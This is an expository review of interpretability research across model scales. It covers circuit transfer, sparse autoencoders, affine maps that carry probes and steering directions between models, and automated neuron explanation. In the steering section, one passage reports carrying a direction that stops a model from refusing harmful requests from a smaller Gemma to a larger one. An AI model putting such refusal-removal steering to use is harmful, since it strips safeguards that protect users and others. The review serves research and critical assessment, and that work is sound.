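In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods developed on small models work on a large one. They studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions scored 25% and 26%, about chance. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to choose the matching letter.

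Patching worked on the large model. The researchers identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 blocks of neurons) that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter. Some heads gathered information from the text of the correct answer, and others used that information to find the matching letter and raise its score.

Explaining what those "correct letter" heads respond to was harder. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the heads pick out the nth item in a list, whatever its label. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the labels were 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

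The smaller Chinchillas had no working version of the circuit to compare, so this study can't show that algorithms persist across scale, although later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. It does show that patching can be used on a model more than 500 times the size of the smallest GPT-2. It also gives an example of a skill that could not have been studied in a smaller model, although the researchers think the small models failed because such questions are rare in training data, not because the task is inherently hard.

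### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If circuits recur in larger models, a small model's circuit should help researchers find the corresponding one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026).

One method first scores every attention head and block of neurons in the small model by its importance to a task. A table of learned numbers then converts these scores into scores for the larger model's components. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the table has 528 rows, one for each component of the smaller model, and 700 columns, one for each component of the larger.

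To train W, the researchers ran the larger model on an altered text that led to a different answer. They then restored each component's original activation in proportion to its predicted importance. They adjusted W to make the model's output match its output on the original text, with a penalty for restoring too many components. The method doesn't require finding the larger model's circuit first.

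Each predicted circuit's score is its average faithfulness as increasing shares of the components are kept. Predictions from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 3-billion-parameter one averaged 0.44 over six tasks, even though W had never been trained on the task being tested. A random W scored 0.25, and scoring the larger model's components directly gave 0.38.

The results were much worse for other pairs. The table shows the scores on multiple-choice questions, with W trained by the best of up to three methods. Shao and colleagues report the predicted score as a share of the direct one, but even a random W gives part of that share. The last column therefore shows how much of the gap between the random and direct scores the prediction closed.

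| Small model → larger model | Random | Predicted | Direct | Predicted ÷ direct | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

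For Qwen, the small model's circuit was almost no use. The first row looks impressive partly because direct scoring, the method used for comparison, did less than half as well on the 3-billion-parameter Llama as on any other target in the table. Shao and colleagues suggest that direct scoring becomes less reliable as models grow, but it scored 1.02 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

To test whether the small model's circuit mattered, they shuffled the scores among the small model's components before applying W. On most tasks, this brought the result close to the random score. But on one set of easy science questions, the shuffled scores still reached 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones. On those questions, W had apparently learned which of the larger model's components are generally useful, and relied little on the small model's scores.

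Training W requires overwriting the larger model's activations, so the method is mainly useful for saving work on open-weight models. In the experiments, prediction was often easier from the larger model to the smaller one than the reverse.

### Whether attention design matters more than size

Differences in design could be one reason circuits fail to carry over. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, as in GPT-2, each attention head calculates for itself what information it can copy from earlier tokens. Qwen uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share that part of the calculation to save memory.

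Venkatesh disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cut a model's performance by 80%. Each cell lists the models from smallest to largest. The last row uses only facts that every model in the family knew.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeating a random sequence (induction) | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
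| Recalling facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The counts differ much more between the families than between sizes. Venkatesh had to disable 135 of the smallest Pythia's 144 heads before it stopped producing the facts. He concludes that attention design is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is.

He also reports that the way Qwen recalls facts changes suddenly with model size. Disabling every head in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the smallest Qwen, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. In the smallest model, the most important head was in a later layer. If this is right, a circuit found in a small model could mislead researchers about a larger one in the same family. But he tested only three sizes, one of them below the supposed threshold, which is too few to establish where the change happens or how abrupt it is. The paper is also inconsistent about the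 smallest Qwen, which needs eight ablations according to the text and one according to the table of results.

The larger claim about attention design has problems too. Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention design. Because Qwen's heads share part of their calculation, a single ablation may disable six or seven of them, which would make the counts hard to compare. Destroying the first layer might also prevent a model from processing its input at all. Venkatesh's control, disabling a random head in the middle of the network, doesn't test for this.

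The models also did not do the name task very well. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia had average log-odds of 0.41, which makes the right name only 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one. Another 2026 study measured log-odds of 4.0 on a slightly smaller Pythia, so the models may not have used the usual circuit on Venkatesh's sentences.

### One task, three models, different heads

That other study, Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), compares three models of about the same size: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu grouped attention heads by what they attend to, using the types known from GPT-2, and then disabled each group to see whether the model depended on it.

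The table shows the change in each model's accuracy on the name task, in percentage points. Before any ablation, Pythia scored 90%, OLMo 88% and OLMoE 59%.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. Pythia had heads that attended to the right name, as GPT-2's name movers do, but it did slightly better without them. So a head that looks like a known component may not have the same function. This fits the earlier finding that average attention weights agree closely across models but explain little about their answers.

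Xu also tested the models on completing years, continuing sequences such as days of the week, and remembering who lives in which city. He claims that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with a similar effect. That seems too strong, because on the city task, disabling previous-token heads lowered OLMo's score by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38, more than disabling any other group of heads did in either model.

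The models are also more alike on the name task than they appear from accuracy alone. Disabling OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy but cut its log-odds from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore mattered in all three models, as measured by either accuracy or log-odds.

Xu's result for Pythia appears to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers contributed heavily to performance on the task in that family. Backup heads could explain the difference. Disabling GPT-2's name movers barely reduced its performance because other heads replaced them, and Pythia may compensate in a similar way. When Xu disabled Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Xu also replaced each head's output with its average over sentences from the task itself,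 a method Wang and colleagues had avoided because it preserves clues about the repeated name.

Studies even disagree about whether the smallest version of GPT-2 can do the task at all. Xu reports that it can't, because it prefers the right name only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The two studies used similar sentences, so wording probably doesn't explain the gap. Until someone does explain it, Xu's figure is a weak reason to doubt the original circuit.

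*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports much more optimistic figures, with circuits in GPT-2 and Llama sharing 38% to 68% of their connections, depending on the task, and circuits in a 7- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama sharing 67% to 82%. These figures need independent confirmation because the method first pairs features whose activations correlate across the two models, which could inflate the overlap. Some of the figures are also higher than the overlap between two versions of one task inside a single model.

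### What each kind of recurrence justifies

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers should specify in what respect two circuits are the same, and he proposes five possibilities. Their components could have the same function, occupy similar positions, form at similar points in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar patterns in the models' weights. In his view, only the same function is necessary, but each further match strengthens the case that the circuits are the same.

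Trott tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. He compared nine training runs of each, which differed only in their random starting point. The heads formed at nearly the same time in every run, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in one layer in some runs and in a neighbouring layer in others. If a head's position changes when the same model is retrained, there is little reason to expect it in the same place in GPT-4. However, Trott measured only what the heads attended to, and Xu's results show that this doesn't establish their function.

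Trott's categories can be applied to the three kinds of recurrence:

| What recurs | Respects in which the circuits match | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of component | Function | Look for such components in the larger model and test whether the task depends on them |
| Algorithm | Function and interactions | Predict which changes to a text will change the larger model's answer |
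| Wiring | Position, as well as function and interactions | Go straight to a particular head and edit or monitor it |

Good evidence supports using the first row across many open models. Evidence from the Pythia family supports the second row for the name task, but that row needs checking in each new model. None of the evidence supports the third row.

### GPT-2's circuits and frontier models

None of these studies looked for a GPT-2 circuit in a frontier model. Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm for choosing names in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Venkatesh studied the same task in models with up to 7 billion, but counted important attention heads without testing the algorithm. Chinchilla is a much larger model, but the circuit found in it was for a task that smaller models couldn't do. Shao and colleagues note that most searches for circuits stop at around 8 billion parameters,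 far fewer than even GPT-3 had.

Companies could run such a check on their own models without publishing the results, so their absence here doesn't mean that nobody has tried. Outsiders with enough computing power could run it on a large open-weight model.

Researchers can also test one consequence of GPT-2's algorithm on a closed model that is still available, by adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" to the prompt. A model that relies only on finding the unrepeated name should start making mistakes, as GPT-2 did. If the model still answers correctly, it must be using something more than GPT-2's rule. Mistakes would mean that it may be using the same rule, although a different algorithm could also produce them.

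## Carrying features and tools from a small model to a larger one

Researchers can try to carry over something simpler than a whole circuit, such as the direction in a model's activations that separates French text from English. Some transfer only a tool, developing a technique on a small model and then applying it afresh to a large one. Others transfer a finding, taking a direction from the small model and checking whether it has the same function in the large one. Unlike transferring a tool, this tests whether the two models are similar internally.

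### What a sparse autoencoder does

Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each of a model's activations as a sum of just a few of them. For the word "Lyon", it might add four times a "French" direction to two times a "city" direction. Researchers call the learned directions features, although many match no recognisable property of the text.

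Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version OpenAI used:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = |x − x̂|²

Here x is the activation. The encoder, W_enc, gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, holds a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's score and adds the results to give the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the offset b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. An older version has no TopK and instead adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the scores, which pushes most scores to zero.

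The features are useful because the autoencoder can use only k of them at once. If it could use them all, it could copy its input x perfectly with meaningless directions. When k is 32, it gets a lower loss by learning directions that recur across many texts.

### The same tool on GPT-2 and GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version. The largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Many features in large autoencoders stop responding to any input. Up to 90% did so in tests without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature autoencoder. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a GPT-4 feature that responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

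Gao and colleagues tested how much the autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage to GPT-4's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. They distrust that measure because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. OpenAI said that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

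The work on GPT-2 small showed that the training method could produce usable features, but it was not evidence about which features GPT-4 has. OpenAI trained GPT-4's autoencoder on GPT-4's own activations, without using the features found in GPT-2. If GPT-2 has a feature for legal citations, researchers still have to check whether GPT-4 has one.

The method itself also had to be checked on the larger model. The amount of text needed to finish training grew with the number of features, n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. A list of features 1,000 times longer would therefore need about 63 times as much text for GPT-2 small and 89 times as much for GPT-4. In a series of models built like GPT-4, the larger ones also needed more features to reach the same accuracy.

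OpenAI released the autoencoders for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, it published only a viewer that shows texts on which each feature activates, so outsiders can browse GPT-4's features but can't run the autoencoder on their own texts.

### Fitting a map between two models

Moving a finding from one model to another requires translating between their activations. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token, and GPT-2 medium, the 355-million-parameter version, has 1,024. Even if both models had the same number of values per token, the fifth value in one would not correspond to the fifth in the other.

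Researchers run both models on the same texts and record an activation from a chosen layer of each, h_A and h_B. They then look for the table of numbers M and the offset b that minimise this sum over all the texts:

Σ |M h_A + b − h_B|²

The result is an affine map, or a linear map M plus an offset. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, M contains 786,432 numbers, so fitting it takes a lot of text. The text can be about anything and needs no labels.

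In this invented example, each model represents each token with only two numbers. The first three rows are enough to fit the map, which turns (x, y) in model A into (2x + 1, x + 3y) in model B. The map then gives the rest of B's column.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First text | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second text | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Third text | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Average of French texts | (2, 2) | (5, 8) |
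| Average of English texts | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| French minus English | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |

The last row is a steering direction. If adding (1, 1) to model A's activations makes it write French, adding (2, 4) should do the same in model B. The offset doesn't affect the direction because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

A probe detects French instead of causing it, so it needs a different rule. Suppose the probe in model A is the score x + y, which is 4 for the average French text and 2 for the average English one. To use it on an activation (p, q) in model B, a researcher translates the activation back to model A and computes the score there. The result is (p + q − 1)/3, which again gives 4 and 2. This probe weights B's two numbers equally, whereas the steering direction changes the second number twice as much as the first. The same direction in model A therefore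 becomes one direction in model B for probing and another for steering. With real models, the two models' lists have different lengths, so M has no exact inverse and researchers fit a separate map from B to A.

Even when the fit is close, the researcher has to test a carried direction by adding it to the target model's activations and comparing the effect with that of the target's own direction. Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change what a model writes, so the test also needs controls. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses three, each the same length as the real direction: a random direction, one at right angles to the real one, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source. The real direction passes only if every control has less than half its effect.

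### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between pairs of models from the same family, including the two smallest versions of GPT-2. They added a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. To test the maps, they ran text through the first layers of one model, translated the activations, and ran the later layers of the other model on the result to get a prediction. The table gives the loss, which is minus the average log-probability of the actual next token, so lower is better.

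| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When GPT-2 medium's later layers ran on activations from GPT-2 small, the stitched model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small does alone. Those layers could use the activations but couldn't make up for what the activations lacked. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to the originals', which is too favorable a description of the other pairs. With activations from the smaller Gemma, the larger Gemma gave the correct token only about 40% of the probability it normally does, and it did worse than the smaller Gemma alone.

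The researchers also carried whole autoencoders through the maps. An autoencoder carried from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 9-billion-parameter one left 21% to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, partly because its features can only cover as many dimensions as the smaller model has. An autoencoder carried from GPT-2 to GPT-2 medium would cover at most 768 of the larger model's 1,024 dimensions and miss anything represented only in the rest. A carried autoencoder is still a good starting point for further training. In Pythia, starting from one cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variation by 30% to 50%.

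Some GPT-2 features carried over better than others. Chen and colleagues sorted them by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different subject. Features that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, tended to transfer fairly well. Features that depended on the subject, such as one for animals, tended to transfer either very well or badly. A feature that switches off a later attention head in GPT-2 small did the same in GPT-2 medium, but it also did the opposite there, which the researchers could not explain.

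Steering results were also uneven. Carried directions made the Gemma models answer in another European language, but they worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for the more common ones. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

### Steering much larger models

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), Bello, Das and colleagues propose that an affine map exists between any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted maps between the same two Gemma 2 sizes, using ten million tokens of web text and other documents for the base models and adding chat data for the instruction-tuned ones. In one test, they carried over a direction that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. In the larger model, this direction had about the same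 effect as the model's own, although each point on their graph averages only 15 responses. The two directions also had closely correlated effects on the larger model's answers in most of a set of multiple-choice tasks.

Their formula for a carried steering direction includes the offset, which Chen and colleagues leave out. In the example above, including it would turn (2, 4) into (3, 4). How much this matters depends on the size of the offset.

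Bello and colleagues also tried to show that the two Gemmas' lists of autoencoder features are linearly related, but this evidence looks weak. They predicted the smaller model's 16,384 feature directions from the larger model's, with an error of about 114. If every direction has a length of 1, as standard training ensures, predicting zero for everything would give an error of 128. Fitting unrelated directions would give about 113, because the fit uses 3,584 numbers per feature from the larger model and some will match by chance. The random numbers they used for comparison gave much larger errors, but that may be only because the numbers themselves were larger.

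Oozeer and colleagues independently studied the same kind of transfer in 2025. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group mostly used a nonlinear network to translate between models and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

Bello and colleagues left open how large a difference in size the maps can bridge. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reduces how much text the model spends checking its own work. He then carried the direction to Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. With the strength tuned for each model, the direction cut the tokens generated on 400 maths questions by 30% to 35% at every size. On harder competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size, because it suppressed useful checks along with useless ones. The carried direction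 can reduce checking in the 235-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't explain how that model decides when to check.

### Between families

GPT-2 and GPT-4 have different tokenizers and training data, so results from within a single model family may be too optimistic for them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted maps between models on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, using each model's activation at the end of the text so that the tokens didn't have to match. They then tested directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in all six source–target combinations.

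The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. For example, if the target's probe ranks a true answer above a false one 96% of the time and the carried probe does so 88% of the time, it keeps 38 of the 46 points above chance (50%), or 83%. The carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the carried probes in 11 of 12 cases.

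These figures make probes look somewhat more portable than they are, because the target's probes were nearly perfect and losses look small near the top of the scale. On a scale that corrects for this, the carried probes kept 65% to 79%, still more than the steering directions in 9 of 12 cases. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in activations on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

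A direction that detects a property well may not steer it well, even within one model. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% as much effect as steering with the difference between the model's average activations on true and false statements. So a direction that detects true statements in a small model may not control truthfulness there, let alone in a larger model.

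*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) reports that transferring step-by-step reasoning from one model to another worked about as well between model families as within one, and about as well as prompting the target model to reason step by step. The target model could evidently reason this way already, so the experiment shows that a direction from another model can trigger an existing ability. It does not show that the two models reason in the same way.

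### Why two models might represent text alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives a general reason to expect maps like these to exist. It argues that images and texts both record the same underlying world, and that a model must capture the structure of that world to predict either one well. Larger models trained on more varied data and tasks should therefore converge on the same representation, even if their designs differ.

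If this is right, it favors large stand-ins over GPT-2, because the hypothesis predicts convergence among capable models and GPT-2 is not very capable.

The evidence for convergence has also become less clear. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they have more numbers per activation and more layers to choose from. After a correction for this, a standard measure of overall similarity between image and language models no longer rose with size. Larger models still matched more closely on which items were near neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

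*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures compare different things, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Two models can also disagree about distances and still be related by an affine map. In the two-dimensional example, the map is exact even though the second and third texts are equally far from the first in model A but not in model B. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), a study of models that process astronomical images, likewise separates having a similar geometry from being easy to translate. Carrying a direction from one model to another depends on ease of translation.

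### Different features from the same model

Autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to a unique partner in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means an identical direction.

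Autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them when trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42% when trained on a 160-million-parameter Pythia. Even with nine autoencoders for that Pythia model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

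This makes it hard to compare lists of features from GPT-2 and GPT-4. If a GPT-2 feature were missing from GPT-4's 16 million, the cause could be a difference between the models or the autoencoder's random starting point. Overlap also fell as the autoencoders got larger. A comparison between models would need the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same model as a baseline.

Similarity between features can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its Gemma collection had started from the same random seed. In an earlier study, this may have made features from different layers look more alike.

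The disagreement may matter less than it appears from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Different runs can also represent the same small region of the activations with different sets of unstable features. Steering directions calculated from differences between averages avoid the problem because they don't depend on an autoencoder.

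Another approach is to train one autoencoder for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates activations from four model families into a shared space and learns 32,768 features there. The autoencoder left 13% to 15% of the variation unexplained for those families and 11% for OLMo, a model it wasn't trained on. These figures exclude any information lost in translation to the shared space. For 590 candidate features, the researchers compared the inputs that activated each one most strongly in different models. For the median feature, 57% of the inputs on either model's list were on both. Sharing one set of features makes them easier to compare across models, but training with a different random seed could still produce a different set.

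### Who can fit the map

Fitting a map requires activations from both models on the same texts, and only OpenAI can record GPT-4's. None of these studies carried a direction from GPT-2 to GPT-4. As with predicting a larger model's circuit, working through the small model can save computation or labelling, but researchers still need access to the larger model's internals.

Outsiders can still check one consequence of certain maps. Chlenski and colleagues show that if a linear map translates one model's final activations into another's and also matches their true-versus-false directions, the two models' log-odds must be proportional. Deleting a sentence must then have proportional effects on both models, so attribution fidelity should be close to 1. The median they measured between open and closed models was below 0.5, which rules out an accurate map of this kind for most of those pairs on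 true-or-false questions. A map could still work for other features or at earlier layers, but testing that would require the closed model's activations.

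## Small models as writers of explanations

A small model can help explain a large one without resembling it. Researchers record the large model's activations and have the small one describe, in plain English, what each neuron or feature responds to. The small model is the explainer model, and the large one is the subject model. Since the descriptions concern the subject's own activations, findings about the small model don't need to hold for the large one. The method's usefulness depends on whether a weak model can describe a stronger one accurately.

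### Explain, simulate and score

The standard procedure comes from a study that paired a strong explainer with a weak subject. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the largest GPT-2. They repeated three steps for every neuron:

1. **Explain.** Run GPT-2 on many texts and find those that activate the neuron most strongly. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
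2. **Simulate.** Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some other text.
3. **Score.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

For each token, the simulator gives a probability to each rating from 0 to 10. Its prediction is the average of the ratings, weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 10 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the prediction is 9.4.

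The table shows how the score is calculated for an invented neuron that activates on "stop" only after "don't". The explainer's description, that the neuron responds to the word "stop", is too broad. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation | Real minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
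| stop | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| before | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | −2 | 6 | −12 |

The products add up to 60. The squares of the fourth column add up to 80 and those of the fifth to 120, so the correlation is:

60 / √(80 × 120) = 0.61

The same description would score a perfect 1 on the sentence "Don't stop me from singing", because the only "stop" follows "don't". In most texts that strongly activate this neuron, "stop" will likewise appear only after "don't". EleutherAI uses a similar example to point out that scoring by simulation favors overly broad descriptions. Adding random texts to the test helps only if some of them contain "stop" in another context.

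A stricter score measures the neuron's effect on GPT-2's output. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in their course notes, the researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and calculate:

1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues found the correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score, and mostly used the correlation because it took less compute.

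### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2

The descriptions scored 0.151 on average. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, received a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

Other researchers tested the descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether a neuron activates on every text that fits its description and on no others, and whether it has a causal role in how GPT-2 handles the concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and they found little or no evidence that the neurons had this causal role.

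Bills and colleagues also varied the sizes of the models. Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, although GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than people's. Atkinson and Feucht summarize the effect of subject size by saying that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. If the roles were reversed and a small model described a large one, the weaker explainer and the larger subject should each lower the score.

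The two trends don't show how low the score would be, because OpenAI did not test a weak explainer on a much stronger subject. A small simulator would lower the score too, even if the descriptions were good. GPT-2 is an especially unpromising explainer because it has a short context window and was not instruction-tuned.

Scores may also fall for larger subjects for reasons that have little to do with the explainer. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. And no short description fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, whichever model writes it. In one experiment, the researchers searched a layer of GPT-2 for directions that were easy to describe, instead of using its individual neurons. The directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Some of this gain was to be expected because the search optimized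 the score, but it still shows that scores can depend heavily on what the explainer has to describe.

### Training an 8-billion-parameter explainer

OpenAI relied on GPT-4's general ability. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce instead trained smaller models specifically to describe neurons. They studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which has 458,752 neurons. They first trained another copy of that model as a fast simulator.

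They then had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the one that scored highest with the simulator for each neuron, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on those descriptions. They used the fine-tuned model to describe 8,000 neurons and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on its best descriptions. The Llama model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

Writing many descriptions and keeping the best helps because their quality varies widely. Four of the five descriptions sampled for one neuron, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. An explainer that is usually wrong can still be useful if its descriptions can be scored reliably enough to find the occasional good one.

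The researchers compared their descriptions with those of a human expert on 100 neurons:

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama without this fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, not the 8-billion-parameter explainer, wrote these automatic descriptions. It had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the human, one of the researchers, averaged about three. The second row is important because the fine-tuned simulator had learned from similar automatic descriptions and might have favored their style. The automatic descriptions still scored higher without that advantage, but both scores fell, which shows how much the result depends on the simulator. Comparing the 0.61 directly with OpenAI's average of 0.151 would therefore be misleading, because that average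 came from a different simulator and a different subject.

The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents a neuron. At that price, describing the 16 million features in OpenAI's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 would cost about $740,000. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that open models with 70 or 405 billion parameters could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features to describe. At this scale, cheap explainers are attractive even to a company that has a stronger model.

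The Transluce study shows that training and repeated sampling can partly make up for a lack of general ability. But the small explainer and its subject started out as the same model, so the study doesn't show whether a small model can describe a larger one.

### Predicting one's own answers

If a model can use information about itself that no other model can get, an outside explainer of any size is at a disadvantage. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have this advantage by measuring how well they predict their own answers.

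The researchers asked a model questions such as what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to complete a certain sentence. The model had to reply immediately, without first writing out the answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both models on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

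| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

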